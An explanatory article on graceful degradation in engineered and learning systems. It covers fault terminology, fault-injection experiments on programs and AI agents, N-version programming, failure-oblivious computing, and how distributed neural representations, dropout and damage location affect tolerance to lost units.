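# Graceful degradation in learning systems: why they can keep working after parts or earlier tasks fail, and when they cannot

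## What graceful degradation means

A system degrades gracefully when it loses performance gradually as faults accumulate. *Using Architectural Properties to Model and Measure System-Wide Graceful Degradation* (Shelton and Koopman, 2002) describes an elevator controller that can keep working after a fault. If the program that decides which floor to visit next breaks, the drive controller stops the car at every floor. The ride is slow, but passengers still reach their floors.

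Graceful degradation is an idea from engineering, where designers of telephone exchanges and similar equipment must plan for broken parts. It also applies to systems that learn from data or adjust themselves while running, such as neural networks, some robots, and software agents built on language models. Many of these systems keep working after damage that no designer planned for. Others fail completely when they lose a single part, or keep running but produce wrong results.

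### Faults, errors and failures

Dependability engineering, the study of when people can justifiably rely on a computer system, distinguishes failures, errors and faults, which people often use interchangeably in everyday speech. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as the event in which the delivered service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the known or supposed cause of an error.

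Suppose a worn-out memory cell changes one digit of a stored price. The bad cell is the fault, and the wrong price in memory is the error. The failure occurs when a customer gets a wrong bill. That may never happen, because the program might overwrite the price before reading it or get the right number from a spare copy.

These definitions apply at every level of a system. A sensor that stops reporting has failed from its maker's point of view, but for the elevator that contains it, the dead sensor is only a fault. So we can't say whether something failed until someone has specified where the system ends and what it should deliver. Failure can also be partial. Avižienis and colleagues use the term "degraded mode" for a state in which a system still offers some of its services, perhaps slowly or only for emergencies. Someone has to specify a degraded mode in advance, whereas graceful degradation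 describes how a system declines, whether or not anyone planned it.

### Neural networks, language models and agents

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products, and applies a fixed function to the sum, commonly one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The units are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next. For example, a network might take the pixel values of a picture and output the probability that it shows a dog.

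A training program sets a network's weights by repeatedly running examples through the network, measuring how far the outputs are from the wanted ones, and adjusting the weights slightly to shrink the gap. Nobody decides what any single weight is for. An engineer can list the parts that an elevator's doors depend on, but there is usually no such list for a trained network, so people who want to know what a weight does mostly have to damage it and see what changes.

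A language model is a neural network, often with billions of weights, whose basic training task is to predict the next piece of a text. It writes an answer by predicting one piece after another. An agent is a language model that works on a task over several steps by calling tools, which are outside software such as a database query or a file read, and using each result to choose its next step. *OccuBench* (2026), a benchmark of simulated professional work such as hotel pricing and emergency triage, averages 16.2 tool calls per task. Faults can therefore occur inside an agent's network, where a weight can be corrupted, or outside it, where a tool can stop responding.

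### The performance curve

Graceful degradation is easiest to picture as a curve of performance against the number or severity of faults. The interesting part is usually where the curve bends. Shelton and Koopman place real systems between a completely brittle system, which fails when any single component fails, and an ideal one, in which every combination of surviving components still has some use.

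Take two invented systems, Slope and Cliff, and assume that Cliff stays at zero once it has collapsed.

| Number of faults | Slope's score | Cliff's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 95 | 100 |
| 2 | 88 | 0 |
| 3 | 78 | 0 |
| 4 | 65 | 0 |

Only Slope degrades gracefully, but which system is better depends first on how many faults to expect. With exactly one fault, Cliff scores five points higher than Slope, and with two it scores 88 points lower. If faults occur independently, the number per mission follows a Poisson distribution. With an average of one fault per mission, Slope's mean score is about 94 and Cliff's is about 74. Below an average of about 0.11 faults per mission, or one fault in nine missions, Cliff has the higher mean because two faults almost never occur on the same mission.

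The choice also depends on the lowest acceptable score. If missions again average one fault and any score under 97 is useless, Slope is acceptable only when nothing breaks, which happens on 37% of missions, while Cliff is acceptable on 74%. Cliff is then the better choice, despite its much lower mean score. If the minimum is 75 instead, Slope is acceptable with up to three faults, or on 98% of missions, while Cliff stays at 74%.

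Slope also loses more with each fault, first 5 points, then 7, then 10, then 13. Its gradual decline over four faults is therefore weak evidence about what a fifth would do.

Measured curves are less regular. *OccuBench* injected faults into agents' tools, with each fault event affecting two tool calls in a row. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, completed 71.5% of tasks with either no fault events or one, 63.9% with two, and 60.2% with four. Under the same four conditions, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Plus completed 69.9%, 61.3%, 54.2% and 49.7%. Both declines are gradual over this range, but the faults were mild, since each one cleared up if the agent tried again.

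### Neighbouring terms

Fault tolerance means full service despite faults, up to some number or kind of fault. An older IEEE definition, reproduced in the software company Squoring's manual, includes the number of faults a system can withstand before normal operation suffers. By that count, Cliff has a fault tolerance of one and Slope has a fault tolerance of zero, so a system can have either fault tolerance or graceful degradation without the other. Avižienis and colleagues warn that a system that masks faults can also hide the steady loss of its redundancy, the spare parts that make the masking possible. Cliff scores 100 whether its spare is intact or gone, so unless something checks the spare, its owner learns of the loss only when the second fault occurs.

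Engineers also speak of systems that fail soft or fail safe. The ISO/IEC/IEEE (2017) vocabulary of systems and software engineering illustrates both with a traffic light. The light fails soft if it keeps alternating between red and green after its yellow lamp burns out. It fails safe if it instead switches to blinking red in all directions, which ends normal operation but puts the light in a safe state, where it can stay without causing unacceptable harm. "Fail soft" is nearly a synonym for graceful degradation, and ISO/IEC's *Fault Tolerance and Failure Strategies* (2016), a working draft, treats it as one. Fail-safe design has a different aim, which is to prevent harm even if the service has to stop altogether.

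Resilience is a broader and vaguer term. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk framework from the US standards institute, counts a system as resilient if it withstands unexpected events, or if it keeps its functions and degrades "safely and gracefully" when necessary. It also describes resilience as the ability to return to normal afterwards. The performance curve does not show recovery; Slope with two faults stays at 88 until someone repairs it.

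A 2010 ISO/IEC/IEEE standard, reproduced in *Robustness (glossary)* in SEBoK, an online guide to systems engineering, defines robustness as correct functioning despite invalid inputs or stressful conditions. A network can misread a snow-covered stop sign because the input is unusual, even when every weight is intact and there is no broken part to compensate for. Researchers don't always separate this kind of problem from faults. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) groups tool faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions under robustness. Its results are a good reason to separate them, because most of the 15 models tested scored near the top of the scale under tool faults, but the models differed greatly in how well they handled reworded instructions.

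### What an average conceals

A performance curve nearly always shows an average, which can mislead badly because it hides whether the loss is spread evenly or concentrated in a few cases. Suppose one translation service loses 5% of its quality on every document, while another translates 95% of documents perfectly and returns the rest blank. Both average 95% quality. For medical records, the blank pages may be intolerable and the slightly clumsy wording harmless. But if the documents are contracts and any translation below 97% quality is worthless, only the second service is usable.

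The difference compounds over a long task. If an agent makes 16 tool calls, each with an independent 5% chance of failing completely and no retries, all 16 succeed only 44% of the time.

Rabanser and colleagues raise the same complaint against success rates as a measure of agents. An agent that always fails on certain known tasks, which its user can avoid, can have the same success rate as one that fails at random. A formatting error also lowers the rate as much as a deleted file does. They leave safety out of their overall reliability score because catastrophic harm in 1% of cases would barely change an average. Their score for faults is accuracy with faults divided by accuracy without, capped at 1, so it captures only one point on the curve. If a test gave Slope and Cliff one fault each, they would score 0.95 and 1. With two faults each, they would score 0.88 and 0.

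The measured curves in *OccuBench* have this problem too, because each of its 382 tasks counts only as passed or failed. When Claude Opus 4.6's pass rate drops from 71.5% to 60.2%, it has failed more tasks, but the scores can't show whether it did each job a little worse. The overall curve can be smooth even if performance on every task drops abruptly.

A score can also be an average over which part breaks. Suppose Slope has twenty parts and scores 95 on average after one random fault. Losing any part might lower the score by five points, or losing one particular part might lower it to zero while losing any of the other nineteen has no effect. The worst-case fault, the most damaging one possible, leaves a score of 95 in the first case and zero in the second.

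Shelton and Koopman's elevator shows how large this gap can be in a realistic design. The ten-floor version has 124 components, mostly buttons, lights and the software that runs them. The elevator can't run without twelve of these, including the drive motor and the emergency brake. If all parts are equally likely to break, a single random fault has about a one in ten chance of stopping the elevator, while a fault in any of those twelve is certain to stop it. To summarise graceful degradation in one number, Shelton and Koopman take the logarithm (to base 2) of the number of component combinations that still work and divide it by the number of components. A completely brittle system scores 0 and an ideal one scores 1. By their counts, the ten-floor elevator scores about 0.86, even though twelve different single faults can stop it.

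Tests with random faults are suitable for failures caused by wear or accident. Deliberate attacks call for worst-case tests because an attacker chooses the target, as does any setting where even one bad outcome is unacceptable.

### Loud and silent failures

The curve also doesn't show whether anyone can tell that something has gone wrong. A loud failure produces an error signal, such as a message that a database did not respond in time. A silent failure produces a normal-looking but wrong result without a signal. The ISO/IEC draft points out that an undiscovered incorrect result can do more damage than a service that stops. Older texts use these words differently. Avižienis and colleagues call a failure "silent" when no service arrives at all, and "unsignaled" when it comes without a warning.

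Many models of graceful degradation leave out failures that are hard to notice. In Shelton and Koopman's model, a failed component stops sending data, so the rest of the system can detect the gap. They state that the model does not cover components that send well-formed but false information. This omission is serious for language-model agents, because an agent can keep returning well-formed answers while doing worse on some tasks. *MeshHeal* (2026), a paper on networks of such agents, studies this condition under the name "gray failure".

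### Three ways to continue after a fault

Sometimes the remaining parts are enough. A sensor at each floor detects when the elevator arrives, and software also calculates this from the car's position. If one breaks, the other is already running. The system doesn't have to detect the fault or choose a response, so this is the fastest way to keep working after one part fails, and the only way for a system that cannot change.

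A system can also reconfigure itself after a fault. *A technique for specifying dynamically reconfigurable embedded systems* (Rawashdeh and Lumpp, 2005) describes control software whose modules come in several versions with different hardware demands. When a fault occurs, the system changes its configuration and offers a lower level of service. A learning system can go further and adjust its weights or control settings to suit the damage, as when a robot with a broken leg learns a new way to walk. Such changes take time and require some evidence that performance has dropped.

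A system can also leave its parts as they are and look for another way to do the task. In one test in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026), an agent that could not use a map-search tool reported the problem and offered other approaches. This helps only if another approach exists and the user finds the result acceptable.

Success at one of these is poor evidence of success at another. A language model might lose many of its weights with little effect but, when used as an agent, still give up the first time a tool times out. Silent failures make both self-repair and rerouting harder, because an agent with a plausible wrong answer has no obvious reason to start either.

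## Why conventional software often breaks at once, and when it does not

Conventional software, which consists of explicit instructions instead of trained weights, has a reputation for breaking over tiny mistakes. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra thought this was inherent in computing. He wrote in *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science* (1988) that changing a single bit, one stored 0 or 1, "can have the most drastic consequences".

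### The argument for brittleness

The usual argument goes like this:

1. Each step of a program relies on exact results from earlier steps.
2. Programs have little spare structure, so nothing makes up for a wrong value.
3. One wrong value therefore stops the program or spoils everything after it.
4. Learned systems lack these features, so they degrade gracefully instead.

Suppose a payroll program finds an employee's row in a table, reads the bank account in that row, and sends the salary there. If the row number is off by even one, the whole salary goes to the wrong person.

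Dijkstra defended the claim in a later note, *Why "heavy-weight" bits are unavoidable*, which treats flipping one bit as the smallest possible change to a computer's memory. Even a change that small must sometimes have a large effect on the stored number. Seven bits can store any whole number from 0 to 127, and at most seven flips turn the pattern for 0 into the pattern for 127. Together those flips change the number by 127, so at least one must change it by 19 or more. In ordinary binary notation, flipping the heaviest bit changes it by 64.

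A program could avoid this by using 127 bits and storing a number as the count of 1s, so that flipping any bit would change the number by exactly one. But that takes 120 extra bits, which programmers rarely want to use. Data is therefore brittle partly because it is stored compactly.

### When one value is wrong

Danglot, Preux and colleagues (2016), in *Correctness Attraction*, tested whether one wrong value makes a program's output incorrect. They took ten Java programs of 42 to 568 lines, including a sorting program and a sudoku solver, and changed one value once per run, either adding one to a whole number or flipping a true/false value. They tried every place and moment the change could occur for their chosen inputs, which took about 2.9 million runs. The output was still fully correct in 68% of them.

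Survival rates varied widely among the programs. When a whole number was changed, a program that finds edges in pictures survived 94% of the time, while MD5, which turns a text into a short fingerprint, survived only 29% of the time. MD5's low rate is unsurprising because a fingerprint is supposed to change whenever the text does. Flipping true/false values did more damage and almost always broke three of the ten programs.

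Programs kept working when later steps discarded or corrected the error. The edge finder averages brightness over neighbouring pixels, so a slight error in one pixel disappears. The sorting program picks a number from the list and divides the others into larger and smaller ones, and the list ends up sorted whichever number it picks. The direction of an error can also matter. In several programs, reserving one memory slot too many did no harm, but reserving one too few broke every run.

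So only some steps need exact results. In the sorting program, adding one to a value never affected the result at 19 of the 41 places tested and always ruined it at three. The claim that a wrong value *stops* the program is even less accurate. Of the 33,919 sorting runs that went wrong after such a change, only 564, or less than 2%, ended with an error signal, and the rest failed silently.

These were small programs and very small changes, though. Setting a number to zero instead of adding one to it lowered the sorting program's survival rate from 77% to 63%. Some of the tolerance came from easy inputs. One change to MD5 was often harmless for texts of 100 characters but broke the result for a text of 10,000.

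### How much spare structure programs have

In *Software Mutational Robustness*, Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012) made many copies of each of 22 programs, randomly deleted, duplicated or swapped one piece of code in each copy, and ran the program's tests. On average, 36.8% of the altered copies passed every test, and the rate was at least 21.2% for every program.

Test quality made some difference to how many variants survived, but poor tests don't seem to explain the whole result. Schulte and colleagues changed only code that the tests ran, since a change anywhere else would pass automatically. The survival rate averaged 44% for production software, whose tests typically ran well under half of the code, and 27% for four sorting programs whose tests ran all of it. They inspected 35 surviving variants of one sorting program by hand, and all of them sorted correctly. Twelve differed from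 the original only in the spacing of their output, and ten had changed internal values in ways that didn't matter.

Programs clearly tolerate more changes than the argument implies. But passing every test is evidence of fault tolerance rather than graceful degradation, and the tolerance is limited. If random changes acted independently, the average program would pass all its tests only about 5% of the time after three of them. Schulte and colleagues accumulated 250 changes in a sorting program, but they discarded every variant that failed a test along the way. Their experiment also covered only permanent edits to code, not faults that occur while a program runs.

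### Sussman's account of tight design

Gerald Jay Sussman, a computer scientist at MIT, argues in *Building Robust Systems* (2007) that software is brittle because programmers fit each program so tightly to one narrow job that a small change in the job can require a large change in the program. His argument mainly concerns changing requirements, so it applies only indirectly to broken parts.

Sussman's alternative comes from biology. A person can live with one kidney because two provide far more capacity than the body needs. The body can also get energy from carbohydrates, fats or proteins, each by a different mechanism. Biologists call having several different ways to do a job, rather than spare copies of one part, "degeneracy". Living things also explore, as when a cell grows protein fibres in all directions. Only the fibres that reach a stabilising site survive, so the cell can hold its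 shape without a detailed plan.

For software, Sussman recommends parts that accept a wide range of inputs and produce a narrow range of outputs. Digital circuits already work this way. A circuit accepts a slightly wrong voltage as a 1 and passes on a cleaner 1. This removes noise at each stage before it can build up, which gives programs the exact values they depend on.

Sussman admits that all of this costs money and effort. Designers have to build spare mechanisms, exploration wastes attempts, and general-purpose parts are harder to prove correct. He also argues that requiring a proof for everything makes systems more brittle, because it pushes designers towards narrow parts. On this view, an autopilot should still try to fly an aircraft with damage that its designers never imagined. That is persuasive for an aircraft, which cannot stop in mid-air, but much less so for software that can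 stop, such as the payroll program.

### Why determinism is not the cause

Determinism, the property of always producing the same output from the same input, does not explain why conventional software is brittle. A trained network is also deterministic if its weights stay fixed, the computer does the arithmetic in the same order, and nothing picks outputs at random, but this does not make it more fragile. Adding random choices to the payroll program would not help it handle a wrong row number either.

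Whether a system breaks at once depends on how tightly its later steps rely on exact earlier results, how much redundancy it has, and how narrow a range of inputs it accepts. A program that expects dates in the form 2026-12-05 may reject "5 December 2026", whereas a language model can usually read both.

In all these respects, networks and conventional programs differ in degree, so the original argument overstates the contrast. A network spreads information over many weights, but it stores each weight in bits, and changing some of those bits can alter the weight greatly. A language model also builds on its own earlier text, so an early mistake can affect the rest of an answer. Accepting almost any input has a drawback too, because a network will calculate an output from meaningless numbers that a stricter program would reject.

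### Continuing past memory errors

Programs written in C often contain buffer overruns. The program reserves a fixed amount of memory, writes more than fits, and overwrites whatever comes next. It may then crash, or an attacker may take control of it. *Enhancing Server Availability and Security Through Failure-Oblivious Computing* (Rinard, Cadar and colleagues, 2004) describes a compiler built to keep such programs running. A compiler translates source code into machine instructions, and this one adds instructions that discard any write outside the reserved memory and supply a made-up number for any read there.

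Rinard and colleagues tested failure-oblivious versions of five widely used programs with known memory errors. When they triggered the errors, the ordinary versions corrupted their own memory, and versions with strict checks stopped at the first error. The failure-oblivious versions kept running and handled later requests correctly.

In the ordinary and strict versions of the mail reader Pine, a single email with too many special characters in the sender's name kept the user from opening the mailbox. The failure-oblivious version cut the name short in the list of messages and showed it in full when the user opened the email. In another mail reader, Mutt, the same method cut short the name of a mail folder. The mail server replied that no such folder existed, and Mutt handled that error normally. This was partly luck, because if the shortened name had belonged to another folder, Mutt could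 have opened the wrong one without warning.

The method works best when an error has little effect on later computation. A server handles one request and then moves on to the next, so a mistake in one seldom affects another. Rinard and colleagues expect worse results from numerical programs, in which one wrong number can affect most of the output. The choice of invented values also matters. The file manager Midnight Commander sometimes searches for a slash past the end of its memory area, and would search forever if none of the invented values were a slash, so the compiler supplies a sequence that runs through all the small integers.

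### Retries, isolation and restart

Most software uses less risky methods. The simplest is to try again, which works when the cause is temporary. In the earlier example of an agent with 16 tool calls, one retry per call would raise the chance that all succeed from 44% to 96% if attempts failed independently. They rarely do, because a server that is down will probably still be down a moment later. Retrying can also do harm. If a payment went through but the confirmation was lost, a second attempt may charge the customer twice unless the bank recognises the duplicate.

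Isolation limits how far a fault can spread. The web server Apache divides its work among separate processes, which are running programs whose memory the operating system keeps apart. If one process dies, Apache starts another, so even the strict version of Apache kept serving visitors in the tests by Rinard and colleagues. But having to keep replacing processes slowed it down. When they flooded the server with requests that triggered the error, the failure-oblivious version, which kept its processes running, handled about 5.7 times as many legitimate requests.

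A restart clears corrupted data from memory and returns the program to a known state, but it doesn't help if the cause is still there. The strict version of Pine would reopen the same mailbox, reach the same email, and stop again.

### Several versions of one program

None of these methods removes a mistake from the code, and running spare copies doesn't help if every copy contains the same mistake. N-version programming is an attempt to solve this. Several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions on each input and uses the majority answer. If two versions each fail independently on one input in a thousand, both fail on only one input in a million.

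Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently. At two universities, 27 students each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests, and the researchers then ran all 27 on a million more. Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of these tests, including six that never failed.

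But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such tests, according to a calculation in *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) on the software engineering blog Shape of Code. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. The students had worked separately, but parts of the problem misled several of them in the same way. For example, when deciding whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one student checked whether the angle at one of the points was zero but forgot that it could also be 180 degrees.

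Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version systems may be less reliable than they would be if their versions failed independently, not that they are useless. Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and the pair answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish independence at the extremely low failure rates life-critical software needs.

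AI coding agents have made extra versions of a program easy to produce. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 agent-written programs in three programming languages. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, while about 115 such tests would be expected if the programs failed independently. Many programs calculated the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them. Programs in different languages and from different companies' agents often failed on exactly the same tests.

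Voting still helped, although it does little against mistakes that many programs share. Single programs failed an average of 387 tests, while groups of three that decided by majority failed an average of 131. However, one program with 10,469 failures accounts for more than half of the single-program average. The other 47 failed about 173 tests each, so most of the improvement came from outvoting that one program.

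### The case for stopping at the first error

A system with only two versions of a program can't take a majority vote, but it can still detect that something is wrong when their results differ. Knight and Leveson describe a railway control system around Gothenburg that ran two programs and turned the signals red if their results differed. On the Airbus A310, a lasting difference between the results of two programs disconnected the system that controls the wing's slats and flaps, and the crew could land safely using backup procedures.

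This is the idea behind fail-fast design, in which a program stops as soon as it detects an error. The fault is then easier to find, because the program stops near the cause instead of producing a strange result an hour later. Stopping also limits the damage. If the payroll program checks that the name on the account matches the employee, it can halt before any money leaves. Without such a check, nothing triggers the stop, and the sorting experiment suggests that many wrong values would pass unnoticed.

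Software that keeps running after an error can hide the error. Rinard and colleagues found that the mail server Sendmail made a memory error every time it woke up to check for work, yet the ordinary version kept running. The strict version, which stopped at the error, could not deliver mail but was ideal for finding the mistake. Rinard and colleagues accept that stopping is often better during development, and they worry that programmers who expect a system to survive errors will put less effort into removing them.

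The damage from a software failure depends on how much of the system stops. When the strict version of Apache detects a memory error, it loses one process and perhaps one visitor's request, while the other processes keep running. A system can therefore degrade gracefully even if every part of it fails abruptly, as long as the parts are small, separate and easy to replace.

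## How spreading information across a network limits damage

Each small unit in a neural network works with the outputs of many others, so the units are neither separate nor easy to replace. A network can still lose some of them with little effect if no single unit matters much. Connectionists, who model thinking with networks of simple units, popularised this argument in the 1980s.

### The connectionist claim

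*Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) contrasts two ways of storing items in a network. A local representation has one unit per item, so losing the unit for "cat" erases "cat" and nothing else. In a distributed representation, each item is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in many items. Losing one unit then typically makes the network slightly less reliable on several items instead of erasing one. This claim covers small losses and doesn't imply that a network can survive large ones.

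Hinton and colleagues tested the effect of damage on a network that had learned the meanings of 20 three-letter words. The letters fed into 20 middle units, which fed into 30 units that represented features of meaning. The intact network gave the right meaning 99.9% of the time. With one middle unit removed, it made 140 errors in 10,000 tests, so accuracy fell by only about 1.3 percentage points, although errors became about 14 times as common.

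In 83 of the 140 errors, the network produced the exact meaning of a different word. The meaning units influence one another and pull an incomplete pattern towards the nearest familiar one. This usually repairs the damage, but when the nearest pattern belongs to another word, the network produces the wrong meaning with no sign of an error. Hinton and colleagues compare this to a reading disorder in which a person with brain damage sees "peach" and says "apricot".

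Distributed storage also helped the network relearn. Random changes to the middle units' connections cut its accuracy from 99.3% to 64.3%, and retraining raised it again much faster than the original training had. Even words left out of the retraining improved, because all the words shared the same weights. If each word had had its own unit, retraining on some words could not have repaired the others.

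### Why a sum survives missing terms

The earliest network models of associative memory stored correlations between input and output patterns, according to *Perspectives in Memory Research*. They used linear units, which add up their weighted inputs. Such a memory is simple enough that one can calculate how damage affects it.

Suppose a memory with N inputs stores M random patterns, each paired with a random answer. The patterns and answers are made of +1s and −1s, and each output unit supplies one value of the answer. To store a pair, each output unit multiplies each input value by the output it should give and adds the product to its weight for that input. To recall the answer, the unit multiplies each input by its weight, sums the results, and takes the sign of the total.

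When a stored pattern is presented again, its own contributions all have the correct sign and add up to N, which is the signal. Each of the other M − 1 patterns contributes N random +1s and −1s, which mostly cancel. Together, these patterns produce noise with a typical size of √(N(M − 1)), so the signal-to-noise ratio is √(N/(M − 1)).

Deleting a random fraction d of the weights shrinks the signal to (1 − d)N and the noise to √((1 − d)N(M − 1)), so the signal-to-noise ratio becomes √((1 − d)N/(M − 1)). Because of the square root, losing half the weights lowers the ratio by only 29%.

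An output bit is wrong when the noise points the wrong way and is larger than the signal. For large N, the noise roughly follows a normal distribution, which gives these error rates for a memory with 1,000 inputs:

| Weights deleted | Wrong bits with 101 patterns | Wrong bits with 501 patterns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08% | 7.9% |
| 50% | 1.3% | 16% |
| 90% | 16% | 33% |

Random guessing would get 50% of the bits wrong, so even the memory with 501 patterns and a tenth of its weights retains some information. But even when intact, the memory with 501 patterns makes more errors than the one with 101 patterns does after losing three quarters of its weights. According to the formula, storing five times as many patterns does about as much harm as deleting 80% of the weights. Adding items to a shared memory therefore damages the old ones, which is related to how networks forget earlier tasks.

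A lookup table keeps each answer in its own place, so if a table with 101 answers loses half of them at random, it still gives the other half perfectly. If it guesses the missing ones, 25% of all its bits are wrong, compared with 1.3% for the associative memory. But if each answer is 100 bits long and useless unless every bit is right, the damaged memory gets only about 28% of answers right, while the table gets about 50%. The memory is therefore better for storing pictures, where a few wrong dots hardly matter, and the table is better for account numbers.

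### Whether this requires a neural network

This comparison is unfair to the table in one respect, because the associative memory uses 1,000 weights per output bit to store 101 patterns, whereas the table needs only 101 cells. With 1,000 cells per output bit, the table could keep nine copies of every bit. If half of its cells failed independently, only about 0.2% of the bits would lose all nine copies, and guessing those would make about 0.1% of the output wrong. As long as failed cells can be identified, the table with nine copies makes fewer errors than the associative memory until more than four fifths of the cells have failed.

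The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made a similar objection to connectionism, arguing that conventional computers can also spread stored data over many physical places. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, reply that networks tolerate damage because they give similar items similar patterns, not because they spread data out, so a badly damaged pattern for "peach" turns into the one for "apricot" instead of nonsense.

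That reply is too strong, because the patterns in the calculation above are random and the memory still tolerates damage. Similarity between patterns affects which errors a network makes. A wrong answer related to the correct one may do less harm than an arbitrary one, but it is also harder to recognise.

In *Some Myths of Connectionism*, Berkeley (1997) argues that even if most conventional programs do not degrade gracefully, that doesn't show that they cannot. He is mainly concerned with incomplete or inconsistent inputs, and his example is truth maintenance systems, which are conventional reasoning programs that can work with incomplete information. He adds that graceful degradation alone would not make networks better overall. Both points are right, and the nine-copy table supports the first. The associative memory's main advantage is convenience, since nobody has to plan the copies or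 find the dead cells.

### How many units can fail

The associative memory's error rates are averages over random faults. An engineer sending a chip into space may want a worst-case guarantee, which testing cannot provide. A chip that might lose any 50 of its 150 units has about 2 × 10^40 combinations of failed units to test, each with every possible input.

In *When Neurons Fail*, El Mhamdi and Guerraoui (2017) prove such a guarantee. They assume that the intact network is more accurate than it needs to be, and that nobody retrains it after a fault. They also assume that each unit's output stays between 0 and 1 and does not change too steeply with its input. In the simplest case, a failed unit outputs zero.

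In a network with one layer of units, at least (ε − ε′)/w units, rounded down, can fail without the error exceeding ε. Here ε is the largest acceptable error, ε′ is the largest error of the intact network, and w is the size of the largest weight leading to the output. Each unit outputs at most 1, so losing it changes the result by at most the size of its weight. If the acceptable error is 0.10, the intact network's error is 0.04 and the largest weight is 0.01, any six units can fail. But if just one weight is 0.07, the guaranteed number drops to zero, however small the other weights are.

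A network also needs spare capacity to tolerate failures. If it has only the minimum number of units needed for its task, losing any one of them leaves too few to do it.

In a network with several layers, an error in an early layer passes through all the later ones, and each may enlarge it. So the number of failures the network is guaranteed to survive can be far lower than the number it would usually survive. A unit that sends arbitrary values is more dangerous than one that stops sending values, and if nothing limits the size of those arbitrary values, a single such unit can ruin the output.

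Many modern networks do not meet these conditions, because their units replace negative numbers with zero and have no upper limit on their outputs. In *On The Robustness of a Neural Network*, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2017) extend the analysis to such units and to average faults, and conclude that the most robust networks have small, evenly distributed weights. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee such weights, even in a large language model.

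### Training with missing units

Dropout is a training method that makes a network less dependent on any particular unit. At each training step, it switches off each unit at random, often with a probability of one half. A unit that relies on one specific other unit must then often work without it, so training favours solutions in which several units supply the same information. Researchers designed dropout to stop networks from memorising their training examples, and all units normally run once training is over. Its effect on fault tolerance is a by-product, and El Mhamdi and colleagues noted in 2017 that no theory could predict how large that effect would be.

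Senysh and Bychkov (2025), in *Functional Stability of Software-Hardware Neural Network Implementation*, measured this effect in a project called NeuroComp. They ran each unit on its own microcontroller, a tiny computer costing a few dollars, so that they could disconnect units while the network was working. The network had 20 hidden units, meaning units between the input and the output, and predicted a number from ten inputs. Its mean squared error on artificial test data was:

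| Units disabled | Error with dropout | Error without dropout |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0142 | 0.0128 |
| 3 | 0.0168 | 0.0312 |
| 5 | 0.0211 | 0.0687 |

Dropout raised the intact network's error by about 11%, but after five losses the error was less than a third of the other network's. As with Slope and Cliff, the better choice depends on how many faults to expect.

Performance declined gradually at first and then faster. The first loss of a unit raised the dropout-trained network's error by 4% of its original value, while the seventh loss alone added 92%. Physically disconnecting the microcontrollers gave similar results, with a 5% rise after one loss, a 45% rise after five, and unusable predictions after seven. The paper's conclusion gives a degradation of 10–30% for four to seven losses, but its measurements show 30–180%.

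Senysh and Bychkov say that a network trained this way can lose about 15–20% of the units in a layer, because larger losses produce combinations that it rarely met in training. This explanation doesn't match how the network was trained. Dropout switched off an average of ten of the 20 hidden units at each step, and four or fewer less than 1% of the time, so losing half the units should have been the most familiar case. The threshold is better understood as a measurement on one very small network than as a general rule.

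Dropout also did not protect NeuroComp's single output unit or its coordinator module, which passed data in and collected the results, because neither had a substitute. Senysh and Bychkov mention that a designer could duplicate the coordinator, which would be ordinary redundancy.

### Where the damage falls

Whether a given number of faults is harmless or ruinous can depend on where they occur. In *Smart Cellular Bricks for Decentralized Shape Classification and Damage Recovery*, Moreno, Faina and colleagues (2025) built cube-shaped bricks that collectively identify the object they form, such as a boat or a guitar. Every brick runs the same small neural network and exchanges messages only with the bricks it touches. No brick senses the whole object, so the bricks need many rounds of messages to identify it.

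Moreno and colleagues built four objects out of bricks, and when all the bricks worked, every brick always recognised the object it was part of. They then disabled 5%, 10% or 15% of the bricks at random, with five trials for each object and fault level. The plane and the boat lost little accuracy even at 15%. In the plane, messages can take many routes around a dead brick. The guitar did worse because its neck is narrow, and one dead brick there can cut the object into two parts that cannot communicate.

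These faults were fairly mild, because when a brick stops sending messages, its neighbours use zeros instead, just as they do where no brick is attached. A brick that sent false messages might do more harm, but the experiment did not test this. The bricks also tolerate faults partly because each one holds a full copy of the shared network's weights.

The location of damage also matters in the associative memory. With 101 patterns, deleting half the weights at random makes 1.3% of the output wrong. Deleting every weight of half the output units removes the same number of weights but makes about 25% of the output wrong, because those units are then right only half the time, by chance.

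In the brain, damage to a region on one side often does less harm than partial damage to the same region on both sides. Surgeons can remove the front part of one temporal lobe, a region involved in knowledge of what words and objects mean, and the patient may still score normally on standard tests of that knowledge. Partial damage to the region on both sides can cause severe problems. Schapiro, McClelland and colleagues (2013), in *Why Bilateral Damage Is Worse than Unilateral Damage to the Brain*, caution that nobody can compare the amounts of lost tissue exactly. Patients with one-sided damage still took two to three times as long to answer as healthy people.

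Researchers trained a model network with a left and a right half to link the names, pictures and descriptions of 48 objects. To keep the total damage equal, they then removed either a share of the connections in both halves or twice that share in one half. Damage to both halves impaired the network much more than damage to one, and even cutting every connection in one half had a fairly small effect.

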